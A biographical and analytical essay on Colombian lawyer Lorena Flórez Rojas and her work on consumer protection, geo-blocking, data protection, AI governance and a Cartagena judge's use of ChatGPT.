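# Lorena Flórez Rojas: her career and work in technology law

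## Legal training in Bogotá, Tilburg and Pisa, 2008 to 2019

María Lorena Flórez Rojas is a Colombian lawyer who specialises in technology law, particularly how new technologies affect consumers. She teaches at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands, where she was Assistant Professor in Technology Law in July 2024, according to the university's *M.L. (Lorena) Flórez Rojas, PhD*. She trained in Colombia, the Netherlands and Italy, and most of her writing from those years is about people who buy online from companies they cannot easily hold to account.

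The dates for this period come mainly from Flórez Rojas's own CVs, one from about 2022 and one from 2024. Only the earlier CV names her theses, supervisors and scholarships.

She studied law at Los Andes University in Bogotá from August 2008 to August 2013. Her thesis, in Spanish, was about payment reversal in electronic commerce, a right Colombia had added to its consumer law in 2011. Her supervisor was Nelson Remolina Angarita, who directed the university's postgraduate programme in commercial law and GECTI, its study group on internet and e-commerce law. She held a Ciro Angarita scholarship from 2011 to 2013, became a research fellow of GECTI in 2012 and finished among the top ten law graduates of 2013.

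She also worked for Remolina's programmes while she studied. In the older CV she lists herself as coordinator of GECTI and of the commercial law programme from January 2010 to June 2014, organising events on data protection and e-commerce, running training courses and preparing consultancies. The 2024 CV omits the post and dates her membership of GECTI from 2012. A paper of June 2012 and Foros ISIS's *La desconfianza frena las ventas en línea*, a Los Andes report on a forum of May 2013, also name her as coordinator, but only the older CV supports the 2010 start.

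She practised law only briefly. From July 2013 to June 2014 she drafted privacy policies, website terms and e-commerce contracts for several companies. Between October 2013 and January 2014 she was also a junior lawyer at the Bogotá firm Peña, González & Abogados, where she wrote memoranda on e-commerce and the rights of financial customers. The firm is also missing from the 2024 CV.

### Reversal of payment

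Reversal of payment lets an online buyer recover money through the payment system. Under Article 51 of Law 1480 of 2011, Colombia's Consumer Statute, a buyer who paid by credit card has five working days to complain to the seller and must also notify the card issuer, which then reverses the payment together with the other companies in the payment chain. The right covers fraud, charges for things the buyer never ordered, and goods that fail to arrive, differ from the order or are defective. A customer who pays a subscription by automatic debit can reverse a payment without giving a reason.

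The right matters most when the seller is abroad. Remolina Angarita and Flórez Rojas (2012) had pointed out in *La protección del consumidor en el contexto del comercio electrónico* that the Statute's e-commerce duties apply to suppliers located in Colombia, and that Colombian authorities have few tools against anyone else. They looked to cooperation between national consumer agencies, for instance through the complaints portal econsumer.gov, but conceded that agencies need not act on the complaints they receive there.

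A year later Flórez Rojas had found a more practical way around the problem. *La reversión del pago dentro del contexto del comercio electrónico* (2013) gives the example of a Colombian whose Visa card is charged five million pesos for a supposed purchase from a Chinese website. The cardholder claims the money from Visa without having to approach a consumer authority in China. She thought the mechanism was good enough for other countries to copy.

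Much of the article, though, is about gaps in Article 51, including whether it covers services. In 2012 the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, Colombia's consumer authority, said in response to a query that the main grounds for reversal covered only goods. Flórez Rojas disagrees, because Article 51 refers to products and Article 5 defines a product as any good or service. On the authority's reading, a person who paid for a one-off service that never took place would have no claim.

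Another gap is that the Statute covers cards and "any other electronic payment instrument" without defining that phrase. If Colombian lawyers borrowed the definition in a 1997 European recommendation, a buyer who ordered online, printed the payment slip and paid at a bank counter would not have the right, even though the sale took place online. She calls that result incoherent.

She criticizes the rules about money most strongly. The Statute makes the consumer pay to return the product in every case. She considers this a mistake by the legislature and thinks the trader should pay when the goods are defective, wrong or unordered. The Statute also sets no deadline for the refund, and the Superintendence had asked only for a reasonable time. She proposes thirty calendar days, the limit for the separate right of withdrawal, which lets a buyer cancel certain purchases simply because they changed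 their mind. If inflation erodes a late refund, she would have the amount adjusted to its present value.

The evidence on how companies behaved is thinner than the legal analysis. Flórez Rojas asked four companies how they handled reversals, and only the airline Avianca answered. Avianca began its checks when the customer's bank contacted it, and she objected that someone might already have flown on the fraudulent ticket by then. She also wrote to four banks. None replied within about three months, although the banks' association, Asobancaria, had proposed the wording of Article 51. She took this as a sign of possible indifference to customers, but a lack of replies alone cannot prove that.

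She then compared the terms and conditions of five online shops and concluded that they had no policy for the reversals the law requires and tended to confuse reversal with withdrawal. Dafiti, a clothing retailer, refused all withdrawals, saying that it sold items for personal use. Falabella, a department store, ruled out cash refunds. She said she chose the shops at random but also because she used them most, so they are better treated as examples than as a representative sample. According to Foros ISIS's *Aplicar el sentido común, una prioridad*, she told the May 2013 forum that the hardware chain Homecenter gave customers credit notes instead of money, but the terms she reproduces in the article promise a refund within thirty days.

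At the same forum Juan Manuel Díaz Guerrero, a lawyer from the e-commerce industry, argued that buyers increasingly acted in bad faith and that rules that were too hard to meet would damage Colombian online businesses. The Statute gives traders some protection against this, which Flórez Rojas describes in her article. If a trader successfully contests a reversal, the card issuer charges the buyer again where funds allow. A buyer who acts in bad faith can be fined up to fifty monthly minimum wages. Reversal undoes the payment but does not end the contract, so a customer who reverses a magazine subscription payment still owes the money.

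She mainly asked for clearer regulation of refunds and return costs. Colombia's trade ministry, Mincomercio, later drafted a decree on reversal under Article 51.

### Tilburg and Pisa

In August 2014 she moved to Tilburg University in the Netherlands for a one-year LLM in Law and Technology. That year she also held a scholarship from Colfuturo, a Colombian foundation that finances postgraduate study abroad. Her thesis, under Lokke Moerel, was on industry self-regulation as a way to resolve disputes between online businesses and consumers. The subject grew out of her work in Bogotá. In their 2012 paper, she and Remolina Angarita had noted that the US Federal Trade Commission saw self-regulation as an alternative way to protect consumers across borders.

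Flórez Rojas then did her doctorate at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, on a scholarship from the school and under the supervision of Giovanni Comandè. Both CVs give its dates as September 2015 to January 2019 and list the distinction cum laude. The school's entry for her thesis, *Geo-blocking as clashing of frames* (2019), gives 7 March 2019 as the start of the examination session. She took up a post in Bogotá in January 2019, so the end date in the CVs may be when she left Pisa.

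In Pisa she belonged to LiderLab, a legal research laboratory at the school, and worked on data protection, e-commerce and robotics. With Comandè she took part in the R.I.G.H.T.S. project and another on health data in the "algorithmic society". With Andrea Bertolini she researched civil liability for harm caused by robots. Neither CV dates these projects. The older CV also lists an undated stay as a visiting researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition. In 2017 she spoke at Pisa's International Robotics Festival about the use of artificial intelligence in law enforcement, some years before AI became her main subject.

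### The Schrems judgment

In her first article from the Pisa years, she turned from goods to data. EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. Under Safe Harbour, which the European Commission had accepted in a decision of 2000, American companies could certify themselves as meeting the standard. Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook's transfers exposed his data to American surveillance. On 6 October 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the Commission's decision. The court also concluded that such a decision must not stop national data protection authorities from examining complaints (Uría Gavilán, 2016, *Fundamental Rights versus Mass Surveillance*).

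Flórez Rojas presented *Legal implications after Schrems case: are we trading fundamental rights?* (2016) in Milan the same year. In her view, the Court's judgment went beyond one transfer scheme and introduced a strict test for any EU legislation that seriously interferes with fundamental rights, here privacy and data protection. The test would therefore have consequences well beyond Facebook, including for data retention laws, which make telecommunications companies store records of their customers' communications. She ends by discussing the effect on European integration and data policy.

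The broad reading has considerable merit, although the strict test was not entirely new in 2015. The year before, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court had strictly reviewed the EU's Data Retention Directive and annulled it. In *Schrems*, the Court applied that approach to a decision about a foreign country's safeguards.

The Court struck down Safe Harbour's replacement, the Privacy Shield, in 2020; a third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, survived its first court challenge in September 2025, but the French politician Philippe Latombe appealed that October, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

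### Geo-blocking

Her other subject in Pisa was geo-blocking, the practice of refusing or changing an online service according to where the user is. For example, a German camera shop's website might refuse an order from a shopper in Portugal, or quote a higher price, because of a Portuguese internet address or a Portuguese address on the payment form. ECC-Net, the network of European Consumer Centres, describes both refusals and higher prices as common forms of geo-blocking.

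In May 2016 the European Commission proposed a regulation against unjustified geo-blocking. Traders could still block customers where EU or national law required it, for instance to comply with copyright, according to the law blog Regulating for Globalization (2018). Flórez Rojas discussed the proposal in "Legal uncertainty: proposed regulation on addressing geo-blocking", a 2017 paper for an internet law conference in Catalonia.

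Flórez Rojas gave the subject a fuller treatment in March 2018 in *Are online consumers protected from geo-blocking practices within the European Union?* Article 20 of the EU's Services Directive already prohibited discrimination against customers in cross-border trade, but she argues that it had failed in practice because its meaning was uncertain and authorities did not enforce it. Meanwhile, better geolocation technology made discrimination easier. She therefore turns to Article 18 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits discrimination on grounds of nationality. She suggests that consumers could rely on it in geo-blocking cases, especially where the proposed regulation was unclear or did not apply.

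This route is ingenious but difficult. The shop refuses our Portuguese shopper because of their address and would refuse a German living in Lisbon too, so a claimant would have to show that sorting customers by location indirectly discriminates by nationality. The claimant would also have to persuade a court that Article 18 binds a private shop as well as a state.

The regulation took effect on 3 December 2018. According to ECC-Net's *Geo-blocking* (2023), it prohibits discrimination against online shoppers based on nationality or residence. In 2025, the European Court of Auditors found that unjustified geo-blocking remained a problem and called for stronger, more uniform enforcement. Flórez Rojas had also found enforcement of the Services Directive inadequate.

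Her doctoral thesis examines the same technology, geo-blocking, from the state's side. A government can control what companies host on its territory, but its residents can still reach material hosted elsewhere. So governments have internet providers block websites that the police or an independent body designate, whether for child pornography, gambling or copyright infringement. The clash of frames in the title is between geo-blocking as a restriction on users and geo-blocking as a tool for enforcing the law.

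Flórez Rojas objects that blocking encourages all-or-nothing thinking, in which people see a restriction as either censorship or plainly desirable. In her example, a ban on hate speech is considered contrary to human rights, while a block on copyright infringement is welcome. This contrast is too sharp for Europe, where many states punish hate speech, but it shows that people can judge the same technical measure in opposite ways depending on what it blocks.

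She wants states and companies to rethink their reliance on blocking, and proposes a common approach based on transparency between users, content providers, internet providers and governments. Transparency would help users who meet a blocked page find out who ordered the block and challenge it. Deciding which blocks are justified is harder, and still requires someone to weigh free expression and free trade against the reason for the restriction. She had presented a transparency-based approach to filtering and blocking at Oxford in 2018. She was already teaching in Bogotá when the examination session opened in March 2019.

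## Teaching and AI ethics projects at Los Andes University, 2019 to 2022

Flórez Rojas returned to Los Andes in January 2019 as an assistant professor of private law and stayed until September 2022. She had previously been the coordinator of GECTI, and on her return she succeeded its founder, Nelson Remolina Angarita, as director.

Flórez Rojas taught commercial law and securities throughout these years and law and technology from 2020, according to Groningen University's *M.L. (Lorena) Flórez Rojas, PhD LLM*. Her 2024 CV also lists constitutional law, law for non-lawyers and legaltech (the use of software in legal work). She taught the ethics of AI and the legal issues of digital technologies to engineers, and the law of digital marketing to business students. In 2020 the university paid her to rework the securities course for "the digital era". She lists herself among its ten best-evaluated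 professors for her Law & Tech course, without giving a year.

According to her 2024 CV, she also went back to consulting for companies in these years, though the older CV, which she wrote while still in the post, does not mention it.

As director of GECTI, she managed the group's academic work and was responsible for the quality of its courses, which covered data protection, legal innovation, digital platforms, cybersecurity and legaltech. She also coordinated the book that marked the group's twentieth anniversary in July 2022, *Derecho de las tecnologías y las tecnologías para el derecho* by Flórez Rojas, Cano Martínez and colleagues (2022). In the foreword, GECTI member Felipe Rubio Torres recalls that when the group began, Colombian lawyers could find little on technology law except in English. The contributors write about the digital skills that lawyers now need under data protection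 law, big data, AI and unfair competition, and regulatory sandboxes, in which financial start-ups test products under a regulator's supervision. Flórez Rojas wrote the last chapter, on algorithms and consumers.

Her collaborators came from engineering as well as law. She worked with Pablo Arbeláez on the ethics of AI and with Darío Correal on blockchain and securities, and helped Marcela Castro update a book on commercial law. Flórez Rojas describes herself as a research assistant on these projects in her older CV and as a researcher in the later one. According to the older CV, she began designing a master's in law and technology in October 2021, with university funding.

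### The ethical-legal toolkit

Her main project at Los Andes was a web tool that lets people check their own AI projects for ethical and legal problems. FAPA, a research fund at the university, supported it from January 2020 to September 2022.

As part of the groundwork, she advertised in Universidad de los Andes' *Convocatoria FAPA Asistentes de Investigación* (2021) for law students who could spend five hours a week searching the literature, mapping ethical frameworks for AI around the world and reporting what they found. The work was to focus particularly on how such frameworks affect data protection.

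In 2022 the project gathered qualitative and quantitative data from AI projects under way at CinfonIA, the university's AI research group, which she had joined in 2020. She used the data to identify the toolkit's basic principles, and GECTI put a beta version on its website. Colleagues' projects were a practical source, but they all came from one university. A hospital or tax office that buys its software may face different problems from a research team that builds its own.

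Users of the tool answer diagnostic questions about a project. Under GECTI's *Política De Tratamiento De La Información Para El Proyecto FAPA* (2022), the group uses the answers for academic research and does not share personal data with other companies. It promises to contact users only if they ask for this on the form, and to delete the information securely once the project ends. The policy does not list the questions or explain how the tool turns the answers into a result. The 2024 CV adds only that users carry out the assessment themselves.

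Flórez Rojas (2023), in *Pensamiento de diseño y marcos éticos para la Inteligencia Artificial*, gives a good reason for wanting a questionnaire of this kind. At least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, but breaking them carries no penalty. A questionnaire can make a team work out what a word like "transparency" requires of its own system, but a team that dislikes the result can still ignore it without penalty.

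### Online courses

She also helped make courses for people outside the university's classrooms. According to Groningen University, she helped create, design and implement "How to make responsible use of artificial intelligence in the public sector", an open online course from fAIr LAC, the Inter-American Development Bank's initiative on responsible AI in Latin America and the Caribbean.

Another was an introduction to AI that Los Andes produced with Coursera, the online learning company, as part of setting up a master's degree in AI. She contributed to the introduction and directed the design of the master's module on ethics, which Coursera and Los Andes funded. Her CVs differ on whether work on the module began in January or August 2021.

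### AI in public bodies

Her first publication from this period was also about public-sector AI. *El impacto de herramientas de inteligencia artificial* (Flórez Rojas and Vargas Leal, 2020) examines software that Colombian institutions had adopted, or were about to adopt, under the name of AI. Her co-author, Juliana Vargas Leal, who also graduated from Los Andes and Tilburg, was then working at the Constitutional Court, one of the institutions they discuss.

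They introduce four tools: Watson at the prosecutor's office, Prometea at the Constitutional Court, Océano at the comptroller's office and Sofía at the tax and customs authority. However, they leave out Océano when they explain their choice of cases. They picked the other three because the tools could affect citizens' fundamental rights, had attracted media attention, and analysed information or helped to make decisions instead of merely automating a process. Choosing tools that had attracted media attention excludes less conspicuous software that officials may use every day.

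In 2018 the prosecutor's office was running several separate information systems that were barely connected. Its management report had already listed obsolete technology, reliance on paper records and delays in assigning cases. Flórez Rojas and Vargas Leal do not object to modernisation, but they worry about haste, since an institution that adopts AI without first assessing the social and economic risks can seriously harm citizens and itself. They also cite warnings from two Colombian civil society organisations, Karisma and DataSketch, that rushed adoption could endanger people's rights in a country where many still lack internet access.

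The two lawyers are also sceptical of the label, and head their case studies "so-called 'artificial intelligence'". Yet their own definition is broad enough to include programs that follow fixed rules, such as one that works out a person's tax as an accountant would. It is hard to deny that much of the software a government office runs is AI under that definition, so their other question, whether a given tool is socially acceptable or desirable, is more useful.

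### Algorithms and the consumer

In her chapter of the anniversary book she wrote with colleagues, Flórez Rojas returns to online shoppers and asks whether Colombia's data protection and consumer laws can deal with what she calls algorithmic determinism, in which software uses what people did before to predict what they will want, and so tends to give them more of the same. One of her examples is a neural network trained on pictures of past American presidents, which predicted that Donald Trump would win the 2016 election. Every president in the data was a man, so the network had no way to learn that sex was irrelevant.

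She also uses the term in a second, technical sense, for an algorithm that always produces the same output from the same input, but her argument depends only on the first sense. An algorithm can fit either sense without fitting the other. A shop could add some randomness to its recommendations and still trap customers in their old habits, and a predictable program could be written to suggest something new each day.

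The harms she describes are opacity, discrimination and the market power of large platforms. Companies build profiles that customers never see, and with some kinds of machine learning even the developers cannot trace how the system reached a decision. A wrong or biased profile can cost someone a loan or an insurance policy. She also describes dark patterns, design tricks that lead people into choices they would not otherwise make. TurboTax, for instance, hid the free tax-filing program it had to offer low-income Americans so that they would use the paid one.

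Her evidence comes from other people's research and from press reports, mostly about foreign companies, and she does not always handle it carefully. She cites researchers who examined about 11,000 shopping websites and found dark patterns on more than 1,200 of them. She then concludes from this study that around 95% of Android apps contain dark patterns, although it surveyed websites, not apps.

Colombia's data protection law, Law 1581 of 2012, does not mention automated decisions, unlike the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. But Article 12 requires companies to tell people how they will process their data, and the law defines processing as any operation on the data. Flórez Rojas concludes that this duty covers automated profiling. She also relies on a 1992 judgment in which the Constitutional Court recognised that someone could combine data from different sources into a "virtual profile"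 of a person.

That still leaves the problem of explaining a decision that nobody can trace. She turns to "counterfactual explanations", proposed by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, in which a company tells people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that a slightly higher income would have secured the loan. The applicant can check the figure, contest the decision or try again later, and the bank need not reveal its algorithm. She leaves for future research whether Colombian law gives anyone a right to contest such a decision.

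The Consumer Statute, whose rules on reversal of payment she had studied as a student, gives shoppers less help. It entitles them to clear information about products and their risks. If a shopping platform is itself a product, its owner must therefore tell users that algorithms analyse their profiles. The owner has no such duty if the platform is only a way of selling other products, which she considers the more usual case. Sellers must state the full price, including taxes, but the Statute does not require them to reveal that the price depends on the customer's profile. She hopes the courts will treat platforms as products, and recommends a right to object to automated decisions and to know which parameters produced an offer.

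Flórez Rojas contrasts her view with that of Michal Gal and Niva Elkin-Koren, who see algorithms more favourably. They argue that algorithms can increase consumers' autonomy, because the important choice becomes which algorithm to use, and people can adjust its settings. She replies that this works only if people understand what the algorithm does, and that at present they do not. Her reply is convincing for a shop's own recommendation system, which customers did not choose and cannot inspect. It is weaker for an independent price-comparison tool, which people can judge by whether it finds them better deals and stop using if it does not.

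A few months later, Flórez Rojas (2022) took the argument about autonomy further in *Neuromarketing vs. libertad y autonomía de las decisiones del consumidor*. She asks whether existing Colombian law can protect shoppers when companies combine AI with neuromarketing, or whether people need new "neurorights" to defend their privacy and autonomy. Neuromarketing measures bodily and brain signals to learn what customers want. Researchers can record the brain's electrical activity or magnetic fields, but both methods mainly pick up activity near the brain's surface. Functional magnetic resonance imaging tracks blood flow through the brain, but the scanners are expensive.

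She accepts that these techniques can save customers time searching and help companies aim their advertising better. But she thinks consumers exercise much less autonomy than they suppose, and cites Gerald Zaltman's book *How Customers Think* for the claim that people make 95% of their purchasing decisions subconsciously or for emotional reasons. She treats this figure as an established finding and relies on it too heavily. A choice can be quick or emotional and still be one's own. And if shoppers had so little autonomy to begin with, AI could hardly reduce it much further.

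Her examples also mix brand influence with algorithmic profiling. In the well-known cola tests, people preferred Pepsi when they did not know what they were drinking and Coca-Cola when they saw the label, which shows that a brand can influence people without any algorithm. Netflix and Amazon infer tastes from what customers watch and buy, without brain scans. This difference matters to her legal question because a right that covered only brain data would not cover a profile built from clicks.

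Facebook's experiment on its users' moods, which opens the article, is closer to her concern. Facebook changed how many positive and negative posts more than half a million people saw, and those who saw more positive posts wrote more positive ones themselves. The measured effect was tiny, but the users did not know they were taking part. Facebook responded that they had agreed to this by accepting its terms of service.

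### Colombia's AI strategy

Her last work from this period, the article on ethical frameworks mentioned above, appeared in January 2023, just after her move to Groningen. In it, Flórez Rojas argues that governments should write their AI policies with the people those policies affect, and that they can use design thinking to do so. Designers using this method study what users need, build a prototype with them, then test and revise it. She pairs design thinking with impact assessment, in which officials examine the likely consequences of a plan while they can still change or abandon it.

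As evidence, she compares public documents from Canada and Colombia. Canada's government began in 2016 with a white paper that it drafted openly with academics and civil society. It then held workshops, one with more than 100 participants, and set up working groups on policy and justice. This process led to a binding directive on automated decisions by government, which came into force in April 2020. Officials revised it a year later in response to comments.

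Colombia's government published about sixteen documents in five years and opened four of them to comment, for roughly 14 to 18 working days each. It also held meetings with business, civil society and development banks, but its reports of those meetings left out who took part and what would happen to their suggestions. Officials released the written comments as a spreadsheet, without sorting them by importance. Flórez Rojas thinks the number of documents wore people out, especially small companies and local groups that could not spare staff to read them all. She also objects that the government looked to Harvard and international banks for guidance and overlooked Colombia's own AI researchers.

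Some critics consider impact assessment technocratic because it assumes that officials weigh evidence and decide rationally. Flórez Rojas acknowledges this and responds that newer guidelines stress participation and different kinds of knowledge. Those guidelines answer the criticism in principle, but her account of Colombia shows how easily a government can invite comments and leave people unsure whether anyone read them.

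The comparison is good evidence that Canada consulted more widely, but it does not establish that design thinking was the reason or that Canadians got better rules as a result. The two governments also had different tasks, since Canada was drafting one directive about its own decisions while Colombia was trying to set a general policy for AI. Flórez Rojas was not a neutral observer, since the first Colombian centre she names as missing from the strategy is CinfonIA, her own research group.

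## Groningen since December 2022: teaching, research and collaborators

Flórez Rojas joined the University of Groningen's Faculty of Law in December 2022, about three months after leaving Los Andes. She was still Assistant Professor in Technology Law there in October 2025, according to the university. She works in the Department of Transboundary Legal Studies and belongs to its Security, Technology and e-Privacy (STeP) research group.

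Jeanne Mifsud Bonnici and Joe Cannataci founded STeP and run it together. One of its specialities is electronic evidence in criminal cases, including how investigators collect data, preserve it and send it across borders. In December 2020 the University of Groningen's *About STeP* also listed surveillance, self-driving vehicles and health data among the group's subjects. By November 2024 its members were working on deepfakes, sustainability and AI in healthcare as well, according to the University of Groningen's *An established, and growing, expertise in Technology Law* (2024).

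Flórez Rojas came to technology law through consumer protection, whereas several of her colleagues study policing or border security. The group member whose work is closest to hers is probably Peter van de Waerdt, who researches how companies gain market power by collecting personal data and how this harms consumers.

In November 2024 she was teaching Introduction to Technology Law and a research seminar to bachelor's students on the technology track of the international and European law degree. Her master's courses were Consumers and Innovation, Law of Sustainable Technology, and a master class on the challenges of technology and innovation. The University of Groningen's *STeP Members* also lists Law in Practice for 2024. Her research interests include teaching, particularly the use of games. The university lists an article on lecturers' worries about students and chatbots among her media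 contributions.

### AI accountability

The law faculty awarded Flórez Rojas a starting grant for a project called "The Meaning and Practice of AI Accountability". People use "accountability" for quite different duties. Suppose a city uses software to choose which benefit claims to check for fraud, and the software wrongly flags a family. A programmer may think the city is accountable if it keeps records of how the software reached its result, even if the family gets no remedy. A lawyer may expect the city to give the family reasons and compensation, while a councillor may want a named official to answer questions in public.

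Flórez Rojas plans to sort these practices into a taxonomy and write guidelines for people who develop or use AI. She is also working on a toolkit to help organisations comply with AI rules, and on an educational game about using AI responsibly in legal practice.

A taxonomy could keep people from misunderstanding each other, but it cannot settle which duties the city owes the family. The toolkit may have more effect than the self-assessment tool she developed in Bogotá, because authorities can impose fines under the EU's AI Act of 2024, whereas the earlier tool dealt largely with ethical principles that a team could ignore without penalty. The game could let law students discover that a chatbot has invented a precedent before they cite an invented one in court. She would have to test whether they would then check their sources more carefully at work.

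The publications on her university profile do not include the taxonomy, the toolkit or the game. One published result of the project is *Algocracia en el Poder Judicial* (Flórez Rojas, 2025), an article about the courts that makes responsibility one of five principles for assessing judicial software.

### JuLIA and the handbook for judges

Her largest collaboration in Groningen is JuLIA, a project funded by the European Commission that trains European judges in AI and fundamental rights. It began in February 2023 and was to last three years. The University of Groningen's *Researchers at the Faculty of Law will develop training in artificial intelligence* (2023) named Aurelia Colombi Ciacchi as the local supervisor, with Lottie Lane, Tobias Nowak and Charlotte Pavillon. It did not list Flórez Rojas, but by 2024 she was contributing research on algorithmic decision-making, according to *Maria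 Lorena Flórez Rojas*, her speaker's biography for ESNS, a music festival and conference in Groningen.

The project covers decisions that software makes alone and decisions that it prepares for an official. It is sensible to include both because the main rule on automated decisions in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. An authority might try to avoid the rule by having an official approve every result without really checking it. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

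The Groningen team promised a casebook, online courses and a workshop for 35 judges. The workshop, JuLIA's *AI in Public Administration*, was scheduled for 19 and 20 September 2024 in Groningen. JuLIA's partners included universities in Spain, Italy, France and Portugal, as well as the institutions that train judges in Spain, Italy and the Netherlands.

The casebook appeared in May 2025 as the handbook *AI and Public Administration*, which Flórez Rojas edited with Colombi Ciacchi, Lane and Nowak. She co-wrote its chapters on algorithmic design, on how organisations adopt AI, and on public decisions made with AI. She and Nowak wrote the five-page conclusion.

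Lucas Haitsma and Ida Varošanec each wrote two of the chapters with her. Haitsma had already published an article on how the Court of Justice deals with discrimination when governments use algorithms to profile air passengers. Varošanec, a doctoral researcher in STeP, studies how private interests in secrecy hinder transparency about AI-assisted decisions. One of the chapters has ten authors, so it may not reflect Flórez Rojas's personal view on every point.

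The chapters follow an AI system from design to use, which is a useful order for a judge. In the benefits example, a designer chooses the data, a manager decides when staff may overrule the software, and an official then investigates the family. A judge who examines only the official's conduct could miss a discriminatory choice the designer made years earlier. This danger is real in the Netherlands, where Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the tax authority had treated foreign nationality as a risk factor when checking childcare benefit claims.

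However, training judges can help only people who get to court. A family that never learns that software selected its claim is unlikely to challenge the software.

### AI policy in Latin America

Flórez Rojas had already criticised Colombia's government for looking abroad for guidance on AI. In *The Shaping of AI Policies in Latin America* (2025), a chapter in a book on public governance and new technologies, she uses a qualitative method to assess the AI policies and strategies of Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica. She describes who took part in making them, inside and outside each country, and how international organisations influenced the outcome.

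She concludes that the five countries gave little space to social and cultural challenges in their strategies because international values had displaced their own.

The influence may well have been strong. Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica belong to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that adopted principles for AI in 2019. Argentina and Brazil are in the process of joining, as Saverino, Trigo Kramcsak and da Rosa Lazarotto (2026) point out in *The Rise of AI Authorities?* All five governments therefore had a reason to follow the OECD's lead.

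It is harder to show that this influence caused the neglect of local concerns. A government might also pass over social questions because it is in a hurry, or because the ministry in charge cares mainly about economic growth. A country that wrote its strategy with little outside help would make a useful comparison, but Flórez Rojas describes international influence in all five of her cases. Deciding whose values count as national is also a problem. A software company in São Paulo and an Indigenous community in the Amazon may want very different things from Brazil's AI policy.

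Saverino and colleagues see more local adaptation in their study of how Latin American countries, mainly Brazil and Chile, plan to supervise AI. They ask whether legislators are copying the EU's system of authorities, and expect countries to adopt broad laws inspired by Europe and then reshape them to suit local institutions, budgets and politics, as happened with data protection. A government must decide, for instance, whether to create a new AI agency or give the work to its data protection authority. It can also draw on regional norms, such as inter-American human rights principles.

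Saverino and colleagues' argument limits what Flórez Rojas can infer from national strategies, since a country may start from foreign ideas and still write a law that works quite differently. But a government can adapt the European model to save money, for example by putting its data protection authority in charge of AI, without consulting citizens about their values. The human rights principles are closer to what she has in mind, but Saverino and colleagues mention them as something countries may use, so her criticism largely stands.

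Flórez Rojas wants these countries to move from traditional "multistakeholderism" to networked governance. Under multistakeholderism, a government invites companies, academics and civil society to contribute, often by commenting on a draft. In a network, these groups would have a continuing role in regulation. She draws on a framework that divides regulation into monitoring, setting standards and changing behaviour. For example, a university might monitor how hospitals use diagnostic software, while patients' groups help set the standards and the health ministry enforces them. She expects this approach to increase transparency, trust and local engagement.

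Sharing the work also makes it easier for participants to blame each other when something goes wrong, an accountability problem of the kind she studies in Groningen. A small organisation that cannot spare staff to comment on a policy document will struggle even more to take part permanently. A network would probably need public money for its weaker members and one authority with final responsibility.

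### Advisory and editorial work

Flórez Rojas also works with international organisations. She is a member of the ad hoc technical committee for UNESCO's Global Toolkit on AI and the Rule of Law, which is written for the judiciary. The University of Groningen's list of STeP members calls her the committee's chair, but her own profile there and EIPA's *Maria Lorena Flórez Rojas* list her as a member. Five other people are credited with writing the 2023 toolkit, so her part was to advise on it. A guide for judges worldwide could easily neglect local conditions, as she thinks Latin America's AI strategies did, and a committee member who knows Colombian law is well placed to notice.

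The European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA) lists her as an external expert. She is also an area editor for algorithmic governance at *Data & Policy*, a Cambridge University Press journal. In October 2025 she was still an external researcher at CinfonIA in Bogotá.

Her other publications from Groningen include "Algorithmic Governance Needs More Than Code: Why Policy and Literacy Matter Now" and "Changing the Narrative: The Founding Mothers of Law". She has also contributed to the press on algorithmic transparency and on whether the law should protect neurorights, a question she first took up in Bogotá.

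## Her work on AI in the courts, 2023 to 2026

On 30 January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, quoted ChatGPT in a ruling about an autistic boy's medical costs. Flórez Rojas had moved to Groningen a few weeks earlier. She commented on the ruling, advised the Constitutional Court when it reviewed the case, and later used it as an example in her main article on AI and judges.

### The Cartagena ruling

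The boy's mother, a single parent without steady work, had brought a tutela, a court action that anyone in Colombia can use to seek quick protection of a fundamental right. She wanted her son's health insurer to stop charging fees for his therapies and to pay for his travel to them. According to the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), a municipal court granted both requests in December 2022 and the insurer appealed. The Cartagena judge upheld the decision because the fees were keeping the boy from health care and the insurer had not shown that the mother could afford the costs.

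The judge then announced that he would use AI to extend his reasoning, and put four questions to ChatGPT. He asked whether autistic children were exempt from the fees, whether the fees were a barrier to health care, whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases, and whether judges should grant a tutela in such cases. He copied the questions and answers into the ruling. He explained that he wanted to save drafting time, not to replace the judge's decision.

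ChatGPT attributed the exemption to Law 1753 of 2015, but the Constitutional Court later relied on two other laws and a decree. The boy won either way, but anyone checking the ruling might have started with the wrong statute.

In a LinkedIn commentary, *A judge in Cartagena (Colombia) claims to have use ChatGPT*, Flórez Rojas accepted that technology was already changing the courts but objected to the judge's choice of tool. Colombian lawyers had research services such as vLex and Legis Xperta, which work with Colombian case law, while ChatGPT's developer warned that it could invent facts. She also wondered how much time the judge had saved, since he had to type the questions and paste in the answers. Her main worry was automation bias, in which people rely on a system so much that they stop noticing its mistakes. She would have liked him to explain why he chose ChatGPT and how he checked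 its answers.

She goes too far when she describes the judge as "leaving the decision to the trending tool", since he had already given reasons for upholding the earlier ruling. She makes a better point about openness when she thanks him for bringing the subject to light and asks how many public bodies were already using ChatGPT without declaring it. He later told the Constitutional Court that he had stopped using it after criticism on social media. Other judges may have concluded that it was safer not to disclose their own use.

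### The Constitutional Court's judgment

The Constitutional Court selected the case in 2023 because the issue was new. It requested information from universities, judges' associations, civil society groups and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The University of Groningen lists the resulting judgment among Flórez Rojas's media contributions, but the court names her as a participant and summarises a joint opinion from her and Juan David Gutiérrez, a professor at Los Andes, filed under the date 31 January 2024.

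They explained that generative AI predicts likely words and cannot tell truth from fiction. They said courts could use it to help with drafting, but they considered freely available tools unreliable and advised against them, naming ChatGPT, Bard, Bing, Llama and Claude. They thought the harm could far outweigh the benefits, especially if the tool was not built for the courts' needs.

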